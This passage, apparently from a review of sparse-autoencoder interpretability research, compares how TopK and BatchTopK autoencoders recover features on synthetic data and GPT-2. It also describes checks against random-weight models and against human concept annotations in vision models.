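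On synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues found that the way an autoencoder selects atoms can determine which features it learns. In the example from the first section, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered only 3, although both had the correct number of atoms and the correct average L0. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types of autoencoder recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all the types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The features they recovered were almost all common ones.

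On GPT-2, however, TopK and BatchTopK were equally consistent between seeds and explained the same amount of variance. Neither measure would show a difference like the one in the synthetic test. Matching TopK atoms directly to BatchTopK atoms could show one, but the seed study compared only runs of the same type.

Some measures detect a lack of real structure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the atoms could still get high interpretability scores, but few reappeared in other runs.

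As another check, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared atoms from vision models with attributes that people had labelled in images. Since an attribute such as "striped belly" may be split between an atom for stripes and one for bellies, the paper allowed several atoms to match one attribute. Its method, which resembles matching pursuit, picks the atom whose activity best matches the label, removes the images that this atom covers, and repeats until adding another atom no longer helps.

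They then used pairs of images that differed in one attribute to test whether the matched atoms switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they tried, only these two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Untrained autoencoders are easier to detect than the partly trained ones used by Korznikov and colleagues. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their atoms often responded less reliably when the attribute changed, so a good match did not guarantee that the atoms had isolated the concept.
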